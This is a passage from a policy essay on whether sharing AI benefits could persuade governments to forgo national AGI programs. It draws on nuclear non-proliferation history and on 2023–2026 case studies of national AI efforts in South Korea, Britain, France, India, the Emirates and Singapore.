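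The outcome also depends on α, the value of ordinary discoveries. With the other numbers unchanged, a laggard too far behind to win would stop research without being offered anything if α were below about 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.5, it would continue unless the leader shared its discoveries, and the leader would share them. Above 0.5, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself and accept a race.

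Higher stakes can make a pact easier because the leader has more to lose in a race. In this example, if losing the race means a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, the leader won't share however small the gap is. The Goldilocks effect also requires fairly frequent discoveries, each with only a small chance of being the breakthrough.

Paying the laggard in cash may fail where sharing discoveries works. Cash doesn't help the laggard keep up, so the gap widens until the leader can safely stop paying. Expecting this, the laggard would resume research before then. The leader can anticipate that, so the deal may never start. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. For other parameter values, though, a cash deal works and a sharing deal doesn't.

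A pact can hold without perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research secretly, but this isn't worth the expense if the breakthrough is probably far off or failures are costly enough.

The laggard's desire for the breakthrough never changes in this model. It abstains because it expects to lose more than it would gain by racing, so the pact works through leverage rather than by satisfying that desire. Neither state has any further choices after the breakthrough, when the laggard loses κ in every period. A government considering a real offer would want to know what it would receive after the breakthrough, and whether a leader with AGI would still have any reason to keep its promise.

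Stafford and Trager use the NPT to illustrate the model, but the nuclear powers already had the bomb when they negotiated the treaty. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that most major suppliers began requiring buyers to join nonproliferation agreements after India's 1974 test. She also found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to sign the NPT. This is good evidence that conditions on aid can persuade states to sign agreements, but not that they reduce the desire for a bomb.

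The gap condition is difficult to apply to real countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, but nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries that represents. Most other countries are probably too far behind to worry the leader, so it has little reason to offer them much. Finke also notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. A state that had abstained could therefore return to the race quickly if it had the chips and the experts. That would give the leader more reason to keep its promises, but would also make it more nervous about sharing.

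### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Sharing benefits, unlike sharing power, makes the recipient better off without greatly changing its power relative to the supplier. A supplier shares power when, for example, it gives the recipient a copy of the most capable model or a veto over how the supplier uses that model. The two can overlap, because a very large payment that the supplier can't take back also makes the recipient more powerful.

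*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what suppliers could share into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a portion of the money AI earns. A government might want a national AGI program for income, security, autonomy or status, and each offer meets these motives differently. In the table, a model's "weights" are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

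| Offer | Motives it could meet | Main motives it leaves unmet | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online access to a foreign model | Income | Autonomy, status | Yes, at once |
| Cash or a share of revenue | Income | Security, autonomy | Future payments only |
| Shares in an AI company, with votes | Income, some status | Security | Only by seizing or canceling them |
| Chips or a data center at home | Income, some autonomy and status | Security against the supplier | Future chips and support only |
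| A copy of the model's weights | Income, autonomy, some security | Access to later models | No |
| Defensive technology or military protection | Security against other states | Autonomy | Mostly |
| A veto over training and use | Security, autonomy, status | Income | Only by breaking the agreement |

Income is the easiest motive for building AGI to satisfy through benefit sharing, and sharing is more promising here for AI than for nuclear technology. Electricity can't do what a bomb does, but access to another country's AGI could provide much of the economic value a government hoped to get from its own. A government that mainly wants growth might save a great deal of money by accepting this access instead of building AGI itself.

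A government that fears the country leading AGI development would gain little from access to its system. The leader would probably have a better version for its own military and could cut off access in a crisis. An ally might accept protection instead, as some countries did with nuclear weapons. A rival would probably want power over the project, or enough capability of its own to resist the leader.

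The supplier's main safeguard, the ability to end access at any time, is a problem for governments that want autonomy. O'Keefe warns that a recipient must not be able to break the agreement and keep the computing power and model weights, which favors online access. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. A government with that worry may want a national program more after seeing the terms, much as Iran cited the Eurodif uranium it never received as a reason to enrich its own.

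A seat in a joint laboratory could give a country status, and voting rights could give it some autonomy if the host government respected them. But the host would still control the buildings, the staff and probably the electricity supply. Voting rights would be worth much less if the host could seize the project once the results became militarily important.

Offers that share power are therefore the most likely to satisfy a strong desire for a national program, but they also do the most to help a recipient build its own AGI later. Stafford and Trager's pact has the same problem, because it lasts only while the laggard stays strong enough to return to the race.

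Making benefits conditional also raises a moral objection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They think people probably also have a separate right to a say in how it is governed. If they are right, a supplier that withholds basic benefits until a country gives up its AI program is bargaining with something it already owes. It could still bargain with benefits beyond that minimum, or with a share of power.

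### How AI differs from nuclear technology

The share of uranium-235 distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material, but no similar measurement distinguishes a civilian AI model from a dangerous one. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company fix them or help an army exploit them. Many proposals use the amount of training computation as a rough substitute. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators revise any limit on computation as often as every couple of months.

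A government may find it hard to say what it would be giving up by renouncing frontier AI. It could renounce nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, but if it renounced frontier AI, it might also lose engineers and companies that it wanted for its hospitals and factories. The benefits offered in exchange would have to make up for those losses as well as for any lost military advantage.

A supplier has much more leverage over a country if it offers online access to a model than if it hands over the weights. Weights are easy to copy and, unlike reactor fuel, don't get used up, so a country that has them can run the model for as long as it has suitable computers. A company can shut off online access immediately, whereas a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it.

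AI has much broader economic uses than nuclear technology, so the possible benefits are larger. But this also gives far more governments a reason to want control over their own supply, since they could use AI in routine work such as tax collection and schooling, which never required a nuclear industry.

Eisenhower could offer uranium because his government owned it, but private companies lead AI development. An American president who promised foreign countries a share of AI revenue would have to tax the companies, buy part of them or persuade them to cooperate. O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace would probably work best if private companies did most frontier development and governments regulated them in good faith. But national security concerns could lead governments to regulate their own companies too leniently or to develop AI themselves.

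The companies also sell their models abroad without asking buyers to give up anything. Dennis and colleagues point out that most countries already have access to several leading models, and that ordinary trade might make benefit sharing redundant. A government can't get much in return for a promise to supply what its companies already sell. It would have to offer something better, or threaten to restrict existing sales.

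### Whether the nuclear comparison is useful

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to drop the nuclear comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI also has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. Finally, even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

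Belfield disagrees about the second point because many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers. AI Frontiers replies that smugglers have already moved many advanced chips into China, that Chinese companies may eventually catch up, and that better algorithms can partly make up for weaker chips. Belfield's numbers show that suppliers have leverage now, but not that it would last for the decades a treaty might need.

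If AI Frontiers is right about chips, suppliers couldn't threaten a cut-off that would end a national program, so an exchange of benefits would depend more on whether governments were satisfied with what they received. The third point could help here, because if AI's value rises gradually, a country using a model slightly behind the best would still get most of the economic benefit and would have less reason to build its own. But AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage. A government that expects this would be much less satisfied with a slightly inferior model.

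AI Frontiers instead favors building on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such bodies can make AI products safer, but they don't try to persuade governments to forgo national programs.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works and argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even without a close match. She accepts most of the differences between the technologies, but argues that the comparison provides concepts for analyzing competition, helps identify policies that might fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One such proposal is "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI, set rules for its use, and share the benefits with others.

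One of the warnings in Hatz's review comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A plan in which American companies keep the best AI and everyone else gets access could look the same to China. Her defense doesn't conflict much with AI Frontiers' criticism, because she doesn't claim that governments could simply copy nuclear institutions. The history can still help predict why a government might refuse an offer, even if inspectors could never count AI models the way they count fuel rods.

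In their essays, Hatz and a co-author draw mostly cautionary lessons from Atoms for Peace. They think trading benefits for restraint would be hard because AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" form and nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. Competition also makes it hard for a leading country to credibly promise to put safety first. They warn that restricting chips could deepen international divisions and provoke the arms race it was meant to prevent.

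One proposed alternative is "if-then commitments", in which developers agree in advance on which dangerous capabilities to test for and may continue unless a test finds one. A government could accept this without giving up its national program, so it would need less compensation at the start. The commitment would be hardest to keep if a test later found a capability that the government had wanted all along, such as a powerful cyberweapon.

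## National AI programs in countries that could already use foreign frontier models

Since 2023 most governments have been able to buy access to leading AI models without promising anything in return. Several, including close American allies, still paid to develop their own, which suggests that access alone did not satisfy them. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts more than 60 countries with a national AI strategy, but reports that only a handful have backed theirs with state investment in computing.

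These sales are only a partial test of proposals to exchange AI benefits for restraint. Nobody asked the buyers to give up a national program, the sellers could cut off access, and most national programs don't aim to build AGI. The record can help show whether access reduced demand for national programs, but not how a government would respond to a binding offer. A country without a program may still want one but be unable to afford it, just as some governments wanted a bomb they couldn't build.

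### What the programs are for

Some governments want models that work well in their own languages and fit their own laws. Others want data centers on their own territory, and a few want to build a frontier model. Foreign AI can replace a national program much more easily for some of these aims than for others.

Language is the easiest need to meet with foreign models. In December 2023 Singapore announced a S$70 million program to develop SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Its researchers trained the first versions from scratch, but from 2024 they adapted foreign models instead, first Meta's Llama, then Google's Gemma, and in 2025 also Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. All three are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Singapore wanted models that worked well in regional languages, so it stopped paying to train a base model, the most expensive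 step, once it could get a good one for free.

Online access to a foreign model doesn't give a government domestic computing capacity. Imported chips do, although a foreign company may own the data center that houses them.

Building a frontier model is the most expensive aim a national AI program can have, and the closest to the national AGI programs that an exchange of benefits would try to prevent. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named the United States and China as the main countries with frontier developers, and said companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also trying to reach the frontier. Dennis and colleagues treat technological self-determination as a separate motive from economic growth. A country could use foreign AI throughout its economy and still have little influence over how the developers design it.

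| Country | Main effort | Resources announced | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models, from 2023 | Up to 4,096 Nvidia chips for the largest 2023 model | National models and an AI industry |
| Singapore | SEA-LION models, from December 2023 | S$70 million | Regional languages |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, from March 2024 | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years | Cheap computing and Indian models |
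| France and the EU | Mistral, a private company, from 2023, and EU data centers from 2025 | €20 billion planned for the data centers | Computing at home and less dependence |
| South Korea | Model competition from June 2025, frontier project from March 2027 | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) proposed for the frontier project | A Korean frontier model |
| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI fund, from April 2026 | £500 million | British AI companies and bargaining power |

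None of these countries had a model at the frontier by December 2026. The strongest public models came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models were Chinese.

### South Korea's search for its own frontier model

South Korea's science ministry started a competition in June 2025 to develop a homegrown model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading models. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry chose five teams and later cut them to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

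The ministry wanted independence as well as performance. The internet company Naver lost its place in the national program in January 2026 after using a component of Alibaba's Qwen in its model. If the ministry had wanted only a useful Korean-language model, borrowing a free component would have been sensible, as it was in Singapore.

The 95 percent target was hard to reach because the leading models kept improving. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as Britain's technology secretary, Kendall (2026) said AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. At that rate, a team that took a year to match the models available when it started would finish three doublings behind, with an eighth of the leaders' capability by that measure.

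By August 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had admitted that the competition's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". The ministry then split its effort in two. According to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), the original competition will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027. Its models are now meant mainly for industry and the public sector, and the ministry hopes to bring them closer to widely used open-weight models. A separate project will try to reach the frontier.

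The second project is much larger. The ministry had planned to give each finalist 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI. Nam reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) that for the frontier project it proposed 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. That is about $290,000 per GPU, so the figure presumably covers much more than the chips. Participating companies must match the state's money, which could bring the total to about 9.4 trillion won. The state would take shares in return, so that the public could benefit from any profits.

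In his budget speech on November 2, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung presented AI spending mainly as a way to raise economic growth. AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026) quotes his plan to spend 21.3 trillion won on AI and related industries in 2027, nearly twice the 2026 figure. Stan's *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (2026) lists another 4.7 trillion won for Korea's own AI model.

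The National Assembly passed an 825 trillion won budget on December 2. The proposed frontier AI funding equals about 0.6 percent of it, so South Korea can easily afford the first year. Later years are less certain because the tax windfalls that helped pay for the budget may disappear from 2029, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026).

Bae's other reasons for the frontier project were that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it "could become far wider than it is today", and that Korea needed a frontier model to respond to cyberattacks and solve problems that were previously out of reach. His deputy, Ryu Je-myung, said global competition had changed completely since April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find previously unknown software flaws. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026)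 also quotes Ryu as saying that the goal of securing Korea's own model technology "has not changed".

Some of the support came from companies that could profit from the project. Ryu said the competition's participants had told the ministry that reaching the frontier would take a project of this kind. Like the atomic scientists who advised India's government, they have expertise that ministers need, but they could also benefit from what they recommend.

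Korean users may care less than ministers about where a model comes from. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public agencies to choose a frontier model over the existing national one if Korea manages to build both. They might also choose a foreign model if it were better. Access to foreign models could therefore satisfy most Korean users but not their government.

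### Britain's attempt to gain leverage

The British government has said it will keep using foreign AI. In her April 2026 speech, Kendall rejected both isolation and trying to "go it alone". She defined AI sovereignty as reducing excessive dependence and gaining leverage on the issues that matter most to Britain. She was worried that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI computing, up from about 60 percent a year earlier.

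The main program is a £500 million fund called Sovereign AI, which invests in British companies. It also gives them free computing time on national supercomputers and helps them get visas for foreign researchers. Its first two investments were in Callosum, which develops AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind scientist David Silver. Kendall said at the launch on April 16 that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026).

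The fund is worth roughly a fifth of the state money proposed for South Korea's frontier project and is spread across many companies, so it's closer to an industrial policy than to a national AGI program. The *UK AI Hardware Plan*, which the technology department (DSIT) published on June 8, 2026, extended this policy to chip companies. At London Tech Week, Kendall described the overall aim as "building the best as well as using the best".

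Buying foreign models can't fully achieve that aim. Kendall wanted Britain to become an "indispensable partner" in the global industry, which means making something that other countries need. Even with permanently guaranteed access to American models, Britain would still be a customer with little bargaining power.

The British company Cosine has a more ambitious plan. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it signed up the telecoms company BT, the bank HSBC and the arms maker BAE, among others, to build what Cosine calls a British frontier model. Cosine planned to train the model, Lumen Sovereign, on Isambard-AI, a state-funded supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is about half as many chips as South Korea plans to buy, and they are from an older generation.

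British experts disagree about how far the government should go. In November 2025, the University of Cambridge program ai@cam concluded in *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) that current policy couldn't yet give Britain enough influence over the AI it uses. By September 2026, technology executives were asking for more than £20 billion for AI infrastructure, over 40 times the size of the fund (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). Many of their companies would presumably compete for the money. The next month, the government announced a further package that included support for homegrown AI companies (HM Treasury, 2026, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*).

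Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues against "rickety national silos of technology". It suggests that Britain, European countries and Commonwealth members develop open-source AI together, because none of them could pay for it alone. Unlike a subscription to an American model, a joint project would reduce demand for separate national programs, because each member would help control the result. But it would also create another competitor, which supporters of a single AGI project hope to avoid.

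### France, India and the Emirates

Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, is a private company founded in 2023. It became a symbol of European independence, though its models have generally trailed the leading American ones. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI infrastructure, much of it from abroad. The same month, the EU announced plans for a €20 billion fund for data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Both plans are mostly meant to put computing capacity in Europe, and European data centers can run American models as well as French ones.

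India wanted both to use foreign models and to have its own. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, and by May 2025 the mission had arranged subsidized access to more than 34,000 GPUs for Indian companies and researchers. In January 2025 the government invited proposals for an Indian general-purpose model. It chose the startup Sarvam in April and gave it access to 4,096 GPUs for six months.

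India's Sarvam went in the opposite direction from Singapore. In May 2025 it released a model adapted from one of Mistral's, and in February 2026 it presented a 105-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch. Both countries could get good foreign models for free, so availability alone can't explain the difference. India is much bigger and has a long tradition of technological independence, which its nuclear scientists also invoked.

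The United Arab Emirates released an early state-backed model, Falcon, in 2023 through a government research institute in Abu Dhabi. Falcon's largest version performed somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The institute trained it on American chips in Amazon's cloud, so it still depended on foreign suppliers. Emirati officials present AI as a way to make the economy less reliant on oil, which gives them a reason to sell AI as well as use it.

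Many other countries have relied on commercially available foreign models. Estonia, for example, arranged in 2025 to give older secondary school students a version of ChatGPT and did not start its own frontier program. With about 1.4 million people, it couldn't realistically pay for one, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would do with South Korea's budget.

### The American cut-off in June 2026

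Governments that worried about depending on foreign models soon had a real example of the risk. On June 12, 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

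Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company said the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the American government lifted the restriction on June 30, after 18 days. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring that Fable was aligned with American interests.

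Alliances didn't protect foreign customers. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and the US refused. Britain had received early access to Fable because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helped check the model's safeguards before release, but this gave Britain no right to keep using it.

Other leaders drew different conclusions. Macron said France wouldn't buy models that the seller could switch off overnight. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American AI. Clemens Fuest, head of the German economic institute ifo, wanted Europe to build more data centers, chip factories and power supplies. He estimated that Europe controlled less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for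 China. Modi's and Macron's responses suggest that a reliable promise of access would have some value to India, but that an ordinary contract would no longer be enough for France.

Companies have also limited access to their newest models. Anthropic gave about 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview so they could look for security flaws, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported on June 26 that OpenAI was limiting the early release of a new model to the United States. In October, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users at first. Governments without early access may have trouble defending themselves against attackers who get similar tools later, even if everyone can eventually buy the model.

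Fear of interruptions alone doesn't justify building a frontier model, just as fear of losing reactor fuel alone didn't justify enrichment. A government can sign contracts with several suppliers and keep a copy of a good open-weight model, which nobody can switch off. This is the AI equivalent of a fuel stockpile, and it would have been enough for most uses during an 18-day cut-off. It wouldn't be enough for a government that needed the best model for cyber defense or expected a permanent ban.

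### Whether access reduced demand

If losing access were the main cause of national programs, governments should have started them after restrictions. The dates mostly don't fit.

| Date | Change in foreign supply | Nearby national decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United States begins requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to parts of the Middle East | The Emirates had already released its first Falcon models |
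| January 2025 | United States proposes limits on chip exports to many countries, and the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a strong open-weight model | India invites proposals for a national model |
| June 2025 | United States had dropped the proposed chip limits the month before | South Korea starts its model competition |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected institutions | Britain launches its Sovereign AI fund |
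| June 2026 | United States bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | South Korea announces a security model in July and a frontier project in October |

South Korea and Britain were both exempt from the chip limits proposed in January 2025, which would have applied to India and the United Arab Emirates. South Korea started its competition while American policy was becoming less restrictive, and Britain had planned its fund well before Anthropic announced Mythos. Restrictions weren't necessary to create demand for a national AI program in either country.

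Restrictions on access to foreign models may have increased South Korea's interest in building its own. Five weeks after the June order, Lee reported in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026) that South Korea planned a security-focused model for its public sector. The much larger frontier project followed in October. But when Ryu explained that project, he dated the change to the Mythos preview in April, before the cut-off. Korean officials could have been reacting to what Mythos could do, the limits on who could use it, or both.

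If the model's abilities were the main reason, this would count against the satisfaction claim, because a better foreign model would have made a government want its own more strongly by making it look more dangerous to fall behind. Supporters of benefit sharing could reply that South Korea might have reacted differently if Anthropic had given everyone access from the start. The two explanations predict different reactions to an equally powerful model that was freely on sale, but no such case clearly separates them.

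OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, which has by far the strongest AI industry outside the United States. That is what we would expect if a lack of access increased demand, but China is also America's main rival and would probably want its own frontier models even if American companies sold to it freely, much as it wanted its own bomb.

Access to foreign models seems to have reduced some kinds of demand for national AI programs. Singapore stopped training models from scratch, Britain chose to invest in selected companies instead of trying to replace foreign models, and most countries haven't started a frontier program. South Korea is the clearest counterexample, since its government had access to foreign models throughout but still moved from a cheaper national model to a more ambitious one.

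### American exports as supplies for national programs

American policy since 2025 has mostly encouraged foreign countries to build with American technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete AI packages, including chips, data centers, models and applications. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump officials saw access to American AI as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. That goal gave the United States a reason to sell without asking buyers to abstain. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, calls the order, issued in June 2026, a reversal of American policy.

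The United Arab Emirates received one of the largest offers, from the United States, but it doesn't appear to have displaced the country's own model development. In May 2025 the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, including a large data center for OpenAI. In September, G42, an Emirati AI company, and a university in Abu Dhabi released a new reasoning model, K2 Think. In November, the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42.

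South Korea's national AI program uses American chips. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs, including about 50,000 for government projects. The frontier project would buy 10,000 more. An American ban on chip exports could stop that project or delay it for years, which gives the United States leverage over it. But the United States has allowed the sales without using that leverage to ask South Korea not to build its own frontier models.

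Foreign companies also supply much of Britain's computing. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists a commitment of up to £2 billion from the American chipmaker AMD and roughly £1.7 billion from the Dutch company Nebius. Nvidia is investing another £2 billion in British startups. Each sum is several times larger than the government's £500 million fund.

Access to finished models can reduce a country's need for a national model, but access to chips makes one easier to build. The American program promotes exports of both, so its overall effect on demand for national models is hard to measure. A package designed to replace national programs would probably offer plenty of access to models and computing to run them, but place some limit on using the chips for large training projects. American exporters have had little reason to propose such a limit because it would reduce their chip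 sales.

### Chinese open-weight models as another source

Chinese open-weight models let countries avoid both American restrictions and the full cost of training. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have both used such models. Developers in the Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen, although the country was by then one of America's closest AI partners.

These models also weaken any American threat to withhold access. A country that loses an American model can switch to a Chinese one that is some months behind, much as a buyer that rejected American conditions on reactors could turn to Russia.

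Chinese models can also raise demand for national programs. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, after reporting that the final training run for an earlier model had cost less than $6 million. India invited proposals for a national model ten days after R1 came out. The reported cost excluded DeepSeek's research and earlier experiments, but it made an Indian model look affordable. Governments could download R1 or try to repeat DeepSeek's success, and India encouraged both.

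Distrust of foreign developers limits how far these models can replace a national one. South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek's service on official computers in February 2025 over concerns about how it handled users' data. Running a downloaded copy on Korean machines avoids sending data to China, but it doesn't reveal whether the developers trained hidden weaknesses or political biases into the model.

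The stated aim of South Korea's frontier project is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. The government proposes to spend $3.5 billion, with matching money from companies, to equal models it could download for free, so a shortage of capable models can't explain the project. The government seems to want the skills to build the next model, a domestic industry that can sell it, and a system it trusts with sensitive work. Free Chinese models provide none of these fully, and their developers could stop publishing the weights of new ones at any time.
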